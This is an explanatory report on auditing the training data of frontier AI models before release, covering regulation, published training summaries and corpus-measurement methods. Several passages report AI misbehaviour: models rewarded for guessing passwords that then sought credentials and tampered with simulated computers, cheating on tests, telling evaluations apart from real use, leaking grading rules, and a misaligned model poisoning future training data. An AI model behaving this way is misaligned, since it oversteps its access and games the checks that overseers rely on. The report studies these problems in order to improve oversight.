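# Auditing the Training Data of Frontier AI Models Before Release

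## What a training-data audit is and why it bears on safety

A training-data audit examines the data from which an AI model learns. It aims to establish what the data contains, where it came from and what it is likely to teach the model, early enough for the developer to act on the findings. The audit concerns the whole corpus, meaning all the data a developer uses at every stage of training. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, the corpus is far too large for anyone to read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) declares more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Auditors therefore work from records, samples and automated searches, and have to judge how far to trust each.

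Audits matter for safety because a model's abilities and behavior come largely from its training data. The UK government included them in a list of safety processes for frontier developers in October 2023, and the checks it described still make up most of an audit.

### How data enters a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from gathering data to monitoring the finished system. Most of the training data enters in the first three stages.

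Developers first collect data by running crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages, and by adding datasets that others have published, licensed or sold. They then clean the data, delete duplicates, filter out some harmful content and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. The data can span many years. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026, and also used text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic's (2026) training summary for Claude Opus 5 gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026.

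In pre-training, the first and largest training stage, the developer runs this corpus through a neural network. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. What it has learned is spread across the weights, which don't change if the developer deletes a document from its disks.

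Post-training turns the base model into a usable product with smaller, chosen sets of data and tasks. Developers may show the model worked examples in a field such as radiology, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Increasingly, they reward it for solving problems that a program can check, such as mathematics or code. Some of the data consists of environments, which are simulated computers, each with a task to complete and a rule for scoring the attempt. Developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Post-training sets are tiny compared with the pre-training corpus, but the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says they have a disproportionately large influence on how a system behaves. An audit that skipped them because of their size could therefore miss important causes of the model's behaviour.

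The OpenAI summary shows how varied training data has become. Besides web data and material from partners, the company trained GPT-6 Astra on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It hired experienced professionals to produce examples of real office work. It also used synthetic data, which is generated by AI models, in this case GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed internal and third-party models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the company's use of synthetic data as increasing. The summary sorts data by origin but not by training stage, so a reader cannot tell whether a given kind of data was a tiny share of the pre-training data or a large part of a small post-training set, which is one of the first things an auditor would want to know.

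Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a much shorter account. It lists public web data, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and the work of paid workers who compare answers and try to provoke bad ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary published with the next version in November.

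### The UK guidance of October 2023

The British government published its guidance on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The guidance describes nine processes, including six that many leading companies had already committed to that July. "Data input controls and audits" was one of two additional processes that the government proposed. The guidance was not binding. The government called it a potential menu, drawn partly from what some companies already did and partly from ideas under discussion in universities and civil society.

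The data chapter has four groups of practice:

- Before collecting anything, developers should settle the legal basis for using the data, consider copyright, and think about collecting less of it.
- They should audit the data before training on it.
- They should respond to what the audit finds, for instance by removing material, adding what is missing or planning other safeguards.
- They should let outsiders examine the data under suitable protection, and share information about the audits with users and regulators.

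The guidance divides the audit into an assessment of the whole corpus and searches for particular kinds of material. To assess the corpus's overall composition, the government suggests looking at the sources of the data, its provenance (where it came from and how the developer obtained it), indicators of quality and integrity, and measures of bias and representativeness. It also says that the "amount and variety of data are simple, reliable predictors of risk", and that they offer a further line of defence where more targeted assessments are limited. The government cites no study for the claim that amount and variety predict risk, which needs empirical support.

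The targeted checks are five searches, each for one named kind of problem material.

| Targeted check | What the auditor looks for | Why it matters, on the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Information about, say, weapons manufacturing or terrorism | It might make the model more harmful in the wrong hands |
| Private or sensitive information | Names, addresses, security vulnerabilities | Users can extract it, or the model may reveal it by accident |
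| Bias | Imbalanced or inaccurate data about groups of people | The model may be less accurate for some people or give a skewed picture of them |
| Harmful content | Child sexual abuse material, hate speech, online abuse | Knowing where it lies shows where the system needs extra safeguards |
| Misinformation | Inaccurate information | The model's outputs are more likely to be inaccurate |

The government wants these checks to extend beyond the pre-training corpus to the data used for fine-tuning, classifiers and other tools, and to datasets that customers supply to adapt a model. To check data at this scale, it recommends automated classifiers with human oversight. It also recommends consulting outside experts, because a passage that would help someone build a biological weapon may look harmless to anyone but a biosecurity specialist.

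The five leave out leaked test questions and material planted to corrupt the model, both of which an auditor would now put near the top. The word "integrity" in the composition list can be read broadly enough to cover both, but a developer could run every targeted check in the table and find neither.

### How data becomes risk

Training data affects safety most directly through the knowledge it gives a model. A model that has learned from detailed material on weapons or cyberattacks may pass it on to a user who means harm. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that controlling data has an advantage over other controls here because it can remove the cause of the risk by keeping harmful material out of training. But a capable model can sometimes work out what its developer left out, as the UK government concedes. The missing knowledge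 can also return through synthetic data. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model whose public version refuses dangerous requests may have had no such restraint when it was generating training data for its successors.

Models create a privacy risk because they memorise some of their training data. A determined user can sometimes write prompts that make a model reproduce pieces of that data, and occasionally a model does so unprompted. It could expose a home address from a forgotten web page, even if nobody intended any harm. OpenAI describes its filters as a way to "reduce" personal information in the training data, which is a weaker claim than removing it.

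Gaps in the data cause harm too, and they are harder to find because a search returns only what the data contains. People whose language or circumstances appear rarely in the corpus tend to get worse output. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems still underperform in languages that are less common in their training data, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. This may be a nuisance in a chatbot but much more serious in a system that gives medical information.

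Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of material in training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Hausenloy and colleagues write that the barrier to entry could be low, because much training data comes from public websites and an attacker can alter pages that crawlers are likely to copy. The attacker could also be an AI model. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, that Anthropic counts the poisoning of future models' training data among eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm. Since developers use so much synthetic data, this risk is a reason to ask which model generated each part of it.

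A model can also pick up unwanted behaviour without an attacker. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that a small share of its computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. The scoring rule rewarded finishing the task, so it also rewarded guessing passwords such as "admin123". Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks without this fault, again withholding the password, and every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials every time. In about a fifth of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the simulated computer in more serious ways. Anthropic reports no comparison with a model that never saw the faulty tasks, so it is hard to say how much of this behaviour came from them. A keyword search would not have found the fault, because it lay in what the scoring rule rewarded and not in any forbidden text.

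Developers judge a model's safety partly by its evaluation scores, which training data can also distort. A model that has trained on the questions may do well from memory, a problem usually called *benchmark contamination*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a case from a coding test called Terminal-Bench. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that exist only in the test's hidden files, as if they had been part of its instructions. Its predecessor never did this. Leaks do not always inflate a score by much. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, two base models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points.

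Safety tests can leak in the same way as these tests of ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment assessment, written by a Claude model at the company's request. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. Such leaks weaken the safety evidence that a developer may rely on when deciding whether to release a model, although they do not make the model more dangerous.

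### Auditing, filtering and evaluation

Auditing, filtering and model evaluation use some of the same tools and are easy to confuse. An audit identifies what is in the training data, filtering removes material from it, and model evaluation tests what the trained model does.

People most often confuse auditing with filtering, because a classifier that flags hate speech can be used for either. A developer who runs a filter learns how much it removed but not how much it missed. OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones) among the measures it may use against unlawful content. An auditor would want to examine a sample of the data left after filtering. Finding harmful material does not necessarily mean it should be removed. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a model may need to have seen racist text to recognise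 and counter it, and the UK government suggests developers might use labelled harmful content to train a model to refuse related requests.

A training-data audit is worth doing even when the model can be tested directly, because tests have blind spots. They show that a model can do at least so much, and may miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The contents of a corpus do not change when someone examines them, so an audit provides a separate line of evidence. A clean audit is still poor grounds for skipping the tests, because behaviour is what matters in the end and its link to the data is loose. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that some abilities may not trace back to particular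 training examples.

Training-data audits and model evaluations work best when each informs the other. If an evaluation finds a worrying ability, auditors can search the corpus for material that might explain it. Evaluators can also test a model's knowledge of virology more thoroughly if an audit finds many virology papers.

### Before training or before release

The guidance places the audit before training, and the argument for that is strong. At that point the corpus is still a set of files, so dropping a source or adding a missing language costs little compared with training the model again. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies will start again because of a late finding. The UK government also wants risk assessed early because a dangerous model can do harm without being released if someone steals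 or leaks it.

An early auditor has no model to observe, so any forecast of behaviour has to come from the content of the data and from experience with earlier models. The government thinks audits are particularly valuable at this stage because there is no direct evidence to use instead. Without that evidence, the auditor also has to guess which material will matter.

After training, auditors can start from what the model does and look for causes, which is a far narrower search, but the developer can no longer change what the model has already learned from. The developer can still train the model further, add safeguards around it, or delay or withhold its release. For example, Anthropic discovered its login-screen problem only partway through the training run. It then audited every computer-use environment and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic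 removed those environments from future runs, but released Mythos 5.1 with a cheating rate of around 15% on new tests of this kind.

Those environments had already passed a quality check, but Anthropic had tested them with older, weaker models that could not find some of the tricks, and had not retested them when its checks improved. A pass therefore becomes unreliable over time, and this may happen sooner the more capable the next model is.

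"Before training" is also an imprecise term, because developers may still be collecting data shortly before release. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's data and 3 September, four weeks later, as the date the model went on the European market. An audit of the pre-training corpus would almost certainly have come too early to cover the most recent data. Developers therefore need to audit each batch of data before it enters training, then review the data again before release, using the evaluation results.

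An auditor who arrives after training needs records of which version of each dataset the model learned from, because the files on the company's servers may have changed since. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum record: the sources, collection method and licence of every component, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the dataset versions that entered training. It also proposes that developers log who approved the training run and which data sources got a waiver from the usual rules.

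## Getting the records: legal duties, published summaries and auditor access

A developer's own audit team can usually ask for any training data records it wants. An outside auditor starts with what the developer has published and needs legal powers or the developer's consent to get the rest.

Companies have tended to publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers including Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, scored major developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but some of the drop may be due to new questions and the inclusion of several companies for the first time. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose more.

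### What each level of access allows

Anyone can check a developer's published documents for gaps and contradictions. Readers can also download and search any public dataset the developer names, although the developer may have filtered its own copy before training. They can't do this if the developer describes its data only as "general web content".

An auditor can learn from confidential documentation how the developer chose its sources and what it designed its filters to catch. A regulator can compare this with the public version, and may be able to fine a company for a false answer. But the documentation is the developer's own description, and an honest developer can be wrong about its data. Anthropic's faulty computer-use tasks had passed the company's quality check, so the company would have described them as sound in a document written at that point.

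An auditor can use internal records and staff interviews to check the company's description of its training data against what happened. With dataset lists, filter logs and records of who approved what, the auditor can trace a dataset from the final training run back to the original purchase or crawl. The auditor can also check whether a source the company claims to have excluded was later added back under another name.

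To check the data itself, an auditor needs access to the corpus. The developer might hand over a sample, provide a search tool on its own machines, or let the auditor run software over the whole corpus. A sample chosen by the developer proves little. An auditor who draws a random sample can estimate how common a kind of material is, but will probably miss anything rare. A search tool can find rare material if the auditor knows what to search for. Running the auditor's own classifier over the whole corpus is the most thorough check and the most expensive.

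Even then, the auditor needs evidence that these are the files the model learned from. The developer can record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each file as it enters training. The auditor can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the recorded ones. This reveals any file that has changed since, but not files the developer never recorded. That limitation is one reason to look for independent evidence in the model's behaviour.

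### What European law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summaries, providers must use the Commission's template and publish no later than the day the model goes on the EU market, both on their website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. They may leave gaps in these older models' summaries if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

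The template covers general information about the model and its data, the sources of the data, and some aspects of how the provider processed it. Its most useful requirement for an auditor is that providers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of all the web domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can name just the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template requires much less detail about private datasets, because the Commission varied the level of detail by type of source to protect trade secrets.

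The European Commission introduced its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) as a "common minimal baseline". According to the notice, the Commission aims to increase transparency so that copyright holders and others with legitimate interests can enforce their rights. The Commission did not design the template for safety audits and included no field for weapons-related material, planted documents or leaked test questions. The think tank Open Future had proposed the categories of data source that the template follows. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad size ranges instead of the precise figures on size and composition that Open Future had wanted.

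Providers must also keep confidential technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers. Under the legal text in Prighter's *Annex XI*, the documentation covers the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and curated the data, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. These details are much closer to what an auditor needs. The Act exempts most open-source models from this duty, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk.

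Customers who build a model into their own products get a shorter version. Annex XII, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to tell them the type and provenance of the data and how it was curated. A hospital buying a medical assistant could therefore learn roughly where the training data came from, but the annex does not entitle it to see the provider's checks for bias.

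Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Each request must give a reason and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. "Any additional information" looks broad enough to cover a developer's audit results, and perhaps samples of data. But according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit content itself, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. EU law therefore gives regulators a good account of the training data, but nobody routinely checks that account against the corpus.

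### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, and it applies to systems released since the start of 2022. Like the EU template, the law covers sources, size, collection dates and synthetic data. Developers must also state whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data.

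Unlike the EU template, the law requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or altered the data. But it doesn't require a list of domains or provide an official form, so developers can largely decide how specific to be. It also doesn't create a confidential file for a regulator to inspect.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued California's attorney general in federal court in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A ruling of that kind does not settle the constitutional questions, but it left the duty to disclose in force.

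### EU enforcement since August 2026

The largest developers were slow to publish their EU summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing that followed the template.

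The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

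The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine.

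The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name, about safety and security. It wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. So far as Virkkunen described the requests, the questions about data concerned paperwork and copyright, not safety.

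Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for training data, because an employee may know that a summary leaves out a source that no outside reader could tell was missing.

### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follow the same template but differ greatly in what they disclose. The Swiss document covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Apertus is less capable than GPT-6 Astra, but its summary is an example of how much a developer can publish when it wants others to be able to inspect its data. The table uses the 17 July 2026 version.

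| Field | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss National AI Institute | What an auditor can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | 17 trillion text tokens; 1 million to 1 billion images; 10,000 to 1 million hours of audio; no video | The rough scale of each corpus |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | 18 large datasets with their licences, and a link to a full pre-training list | For Apertus, which collections to download and search |
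| Crawled domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, without names | "Yes" to using crawlers, without details | For neither model, whether the developer crawled a particular website |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and substantial coverage of EU languages | Over 1,000 languages, in proportion to their presence on the web | For Apertus, whether a language is present and, from the datasets, roughly how much of it |
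| Synthetic data | Three named GPT models, other unnamed models, and the purposes of the data | "Yes", without details | For GPT-6 Astra, some of the models whose faults it might inherit |
| Removal of illegal content | Filters, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers that it "may" use | A classifier for toxic text; duplicate removal and formatting for images | Which methods to ask about, but not how well they worked |

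The greatest difference is in the named datasets. An auditor who wants to know whether Apertus might have learned from a particular set of virology papers can download the datasets that the Swiss institute names and search them. Finding a paper there wouldn't prove that the model saw it, because the institute filtered the datasets again, but the auditor could then examine the filters. The institute has published its code for preparing version 1 text, and in July it listed the version 1.5 code as coming soon. For GPT-6 Astra, the auditor could search only Common Crawl, without knowing which parts of it OpenAI kept.

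OpenAI explains its use of synthetic data better than the Swiss institute does. It says it uses specialised models to fill in subjects, languages and formats where real data is scarce, and to write training examples in areas such as reasoning and safety. An auditor could look up the known faults of GPT-5.4 and check whether the new model shares them. The Swiss institute ticked "yes" and gave no details, though the datasets it names give some clues. One of them, Recap-DataComp-1B, consists of web images for which a language model wrote new captions.

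Neither summary lists the crawled domain names that the Commission's template calls for. OpenAI names kinds of site instead, and the Swiss institute leaves the field out. A website owner therefore couldn't use either summary to find out whether the developer had crawled a particular site, and an auditor couldn't use either to look for sites known to carry extremist material.

The Swiss summary is detailed enough for a reader to find mistakes in it. It gives a single figure of 17 trillion tokens, listed under text, and names no earlier model on which Apertus 1.5 depends. But the model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, describes the new models as Apertus 1.0 with further pre-training, and gives totals of 17 trillion tokens for the larger model and 19 trillion for the smaller. The further training used a mix of text, images and audio, so the summary's text figure probably includes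 image and audio tokens too.

The institute says it excludes data under "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms. But it lists a speech dataset whose terms include a share-alike licence, and doesn't explain which part of the dataset it used. It also removed websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, including from older crawls, but its newest data dates from April 2026. A site that opted out between those dates might therefore still have older pages in the corpus.

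These are ordinary errors and unresolved details, and none of them suggests an attempt to mislead. Readers can find them because the institute was specific. OpenAI's summary has fewer visible contradictions, but a statement as vague as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" would be hard to contradict.

For safety, the weakest part of the Swiss summary is its account of images. The institute describes a classifier that removes toxic text but mentions no screening of images for illegal material, even though much of its image data comes from the web. OpenAI does mention hash-matching. Neither developer reports how much it removed or what a later check found in the remaining data.

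Both documents cover post-training poorly. The Swiss institute lists large pre-training datasets, and OpenAI does not separate the stages of training. OpenAI also states that its disclosures apply to all later releases of the model, so a reader cannot tell whether an updated version was trained on new data unless OpenAI revises the summary.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries it can find. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64 and was still evaluating 16. The page also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the lab had found none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and several Gemini models. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. One summary can cover several versions of a model,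 and the lab may have missed some summaries.

Each summary gets a score for transparency, meaning how fully and clearly the provider gives the required information, and another for usefulness, meaning whether people can find, understand and act on it. As the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains, the graders work through up to 242 questions. They award 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a missing or inadequate one. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, according to how important the graders think it is. The final percentage is:

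score = 100 × (sum of each mark × its weight) ÷ (sum of the weights)

If a section had two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that answered only the first would score 96%. The graders leave out questions that don't apply. A score of 95 or more earns an A+, 80 a B+, 60 a C+ and 40 a D+, and anything below 25 is an F.

The scores below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

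| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | 97, A+ | 97, A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | 86, B+ | 96, A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66, C+ | 47, D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60, C+ | 53, C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58, C | 49, D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 57, C | 51, C |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | 43, D+ | 41, D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 32, D | 24, F |

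No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has earned more than a C for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra scores lowest for usefulness on public datasets (7 out of 100) and crawled data (24). It scores the same as the summary for the earlier GPT-5.2 in every section, so OpenAI's disclosure does not seem to have improved between the two. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) assesses another OpenAI summary with nearly identical scores, and reports that it lost points mainly for general answers where the template encourages detail.

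The grades are a reasonable guide to how well a provider has filled in the form, but they don't show whether its answers are true, because the graders assume a statement is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. The graders chose the weights by judgement, and a second grader checked the first one's marks instead of scoring each summary independently. Blankvoort and colleagues recorded no disagreements between the two on the first five summaries, which would be better evidence of reliability if the two had worked separately.

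A provider can also score well because it has little to disclose. Bria AI trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, which the template has few questions about, and scored 95 for usefulness. OpenAI scored 100 for usefulness on private data without naming any private datasets.

A single section can greatly affect a summary's grades, as it did for Apertus. On 5 August the AI Accountability Lab gave the July summary only a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, because the institute had ticked "yes" for crawlers without giving details (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026). The current grades are B+ and A+, with a far higher score for crawled data, so either the institute has since added information or the lab has changed its assessment. In August the lab also gave full marks for transparency on synthetic data, which looks like a mistake because the July summary has the same bare "yes" there. An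 auditor would do better to read the summary than to rely on its grades.

### The dispute over secrecy

Will Orr, who studies how people make datasets, argues that disclosing a dataset's contents without the reasons for including them does little to make a developer accountable. For example, a complete list might show that a developer used a particular web forum, but not whether the developer knew about abuse on the forum, considered leaving it out, or kept it because the model did better on a test. Someone would need those facts to judge whether the decision was careless.

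The objection is strong when an audit concerns the developer's conduct, but weaker when it concerns what the model might have learned, because a home address in the corpus is a privacy risk whatever the reason it is there. Developers already publish some of their reasons. The Swiss National AI Institute explains why it prefers permissive licences and emphasises law, medicine and science, and California's law requires every developer to provide information about purpose. The more revealing reasons, such as why a manager waived a rule for one data source, are likely to be in internal records.

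One of developers' arguments for disclosing less is that the choice and preparation of data can give a company an advantage, and a detailed list would help competitors copy it. The European Commission partly accepts this, so its template asks for less about some sources than others. xAI's lawsuit goes further, claiming that even California's high-level summary threatens trade secrets. Yet xAI has since published EU summaries for two models, so it can evidently describe its data in some form. The lab scored the Grok 4.5 summary zero for usefulness on public datasets.

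Litigation gives developers another motive for secrecy, since a company that names a dataset full of copyrighted books may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs. The risk to the company is real, but it is a poor argument against the EU duty, because the Commission wants copyright holders to be able to enforce their rights.

The security argument deserves more weight. An attacker could use a list of a developer's source domains to decide where to plant material, and a description of its filters to try to get past them. Publishing the location of every dangerous document that an audit found would also be unwise. But an attacker can guess that developers will crawl the most popular public sites, so withholding all the domain names probably gives only modest protection.

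All three arguments are mainly about publication and have much less force against letting a few auditors examine the data on the developer's premises, under a duty of confidence. Auditors can still leak information, and a court may be able to order them to hand over their notes. The developer could reduce these risks by keeping the data on its own machines and checking the auditor's report for confidential details before publication, but it should not be able to remove findings merely because they are embarrassing.

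### Assurance levels and outside assessors

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an outside audit of a frontier developer can justify. The levels run from AAL-1, which covers audits of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, which is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The scale covers safety and security in general, so someone has to work out what each level would mean for training data.

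For the lowest level of confidence, an auditor might spend a few weeks reading the dataset list, questioning staff and testing some samples, while largely trusting the company to supply the right files. For more confidence, the auditor would choose the samples, compare purchase and crawl records with the training logs, and speak to staff without a manager present. For the highest level, the auditor would need to follow data into training as it happened and have evidence that no unrecorded data had entered. That would be very demanding for a developer that is still adding data a few weeks before release. But an auditor who has only read documents should not claim the same confidence as one who has searched the corpus.

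Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside assessors in autumn 2026, but an assessor can test models, interview researchers and read internal risk reports without seeing any of the training data. Unless the terms of access expressly include that data, readers should treat the assessors' reports as evidence about models and procedures, not as an audit of the data.

For a data audit, those terms would need to let assessors draw their own samples, run their own searches, and see post-training data and reward rules as well as web text. They should also cover data the developer rejected, because an auditor who sees only what a filter kept cannot tell whether it is removing the wrong material. The Commission's August questions about evaluators' access, which Euractiv reported, may reveal what developers currently allow, but the answers will go to the Commission and the public may never see them.

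## Measuring what the corpus contains

An auditor with access to the files can measure which sources the corpus comes from, what subjects and languages it covers, how old it is and how much of it AI models wrote. This inventory combines exact counts, automatic labels and small samples checked by hand. These methods work well for common material, but their errors can be larger than the quantity the auditor is trying to measure when the material is rare.

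### Choosing categories and units

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, asks for the size of the data in each medium, the proportion in each language to two significant figures, and the main subject areas. A safety auditor needs a few more categories.

| Category | Where the answer comes from | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Purchase and crawl records, and the web address stored with each page | Treating a published dataset as one source when it holds millions of websites |
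| Subject | A classifier | Using categories too broad to show a hazard |
| Format, such as news article or tutorial | A classifier, or the file type | Assuming that the subject reveals the format |
| Language | Language-identification software | Leaving out an "Unknown" category, so that every document gets a language |
| Date | The crawl date, or a date on the page | Taking the crawl date for the date of writing |
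| Human or synthetic | The developer's records of what it generated | Counting every web page as human writing |

A source's share of a corpus can also depend on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. One example is Dolma 3, the openly documented corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models. Going by the figures in *Olmo 3* (2025), academic PDFs make up about 1% of the documents Ai2 collected for pre-training but 10% of the tokens, because they are much longer than most web pages.

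Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Ai2 counts 5.93 trillion tokens in its final pre-training mix. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that uses the same mix, counts 6.35 trillion with a different tokenizer. *SwaFlow* also kept some repeated passages that Ai2 had marked for removal, but these made up only 1.63% of the web text, so most of the 7% gap probably comes from the tokenizer. To compare two corpora, an auditor should run the same tokenizer over both or count bytes.

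### Counting and searching

A program can count documents exactly by any metadata they carry, such as a web address or a crawl date. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers could do this for very large corpora without unusual equipment. The toolkit it describes can count and search. To count, the toolkit divides a corpus among many processors and adds up their tallies. If there are too many different values to hold in memory, as with every ten-word sequence in a corpus, it stores a short hash of each one, which causes a few errors where two sequences share a hash. To search, it uses an index of the words in each document to find every document that contains a given phrase.

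Elazar and colleagues ran the toolkit on ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. OSCAR contained 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in. In a simple count of document lengths, the researchers found that nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, which they traced to a set of mathematics problems cut to that length. An auditor can run this kind of check without knowing in advance what might be wrong.

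Those corpora are now old, and developers remove duplicates more aggressively. Ai2's deduplication reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. But deduplication can distort other counts. Where Ai2 found several near-identical pages, it kept the most recently crawled copy, so a tally by crawl date would make the text look newer than it is.

Searching a large corpus has become much cheaper since 2023. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine. Their index is 44% of the size of the text, while they report that the index behind the 2023 toolkit is about twice the size of the text. The new index can count occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a thousand terabytes, would take 1,200 days on one machine or less than a day on 1,500 machines. Expense is therefore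 no longer a good reason for a frontier developer to lack a searchable copy of its corpus.

An exact search finds only the string that the auditor typed, so a count of zero does not show that the corpus contains nothing on the subject. A search for a toxin's common name, for example, will miss papers that give only its chemical formula and documents that misspell the name or write it in another language.

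### Classifying what metadata cannot show

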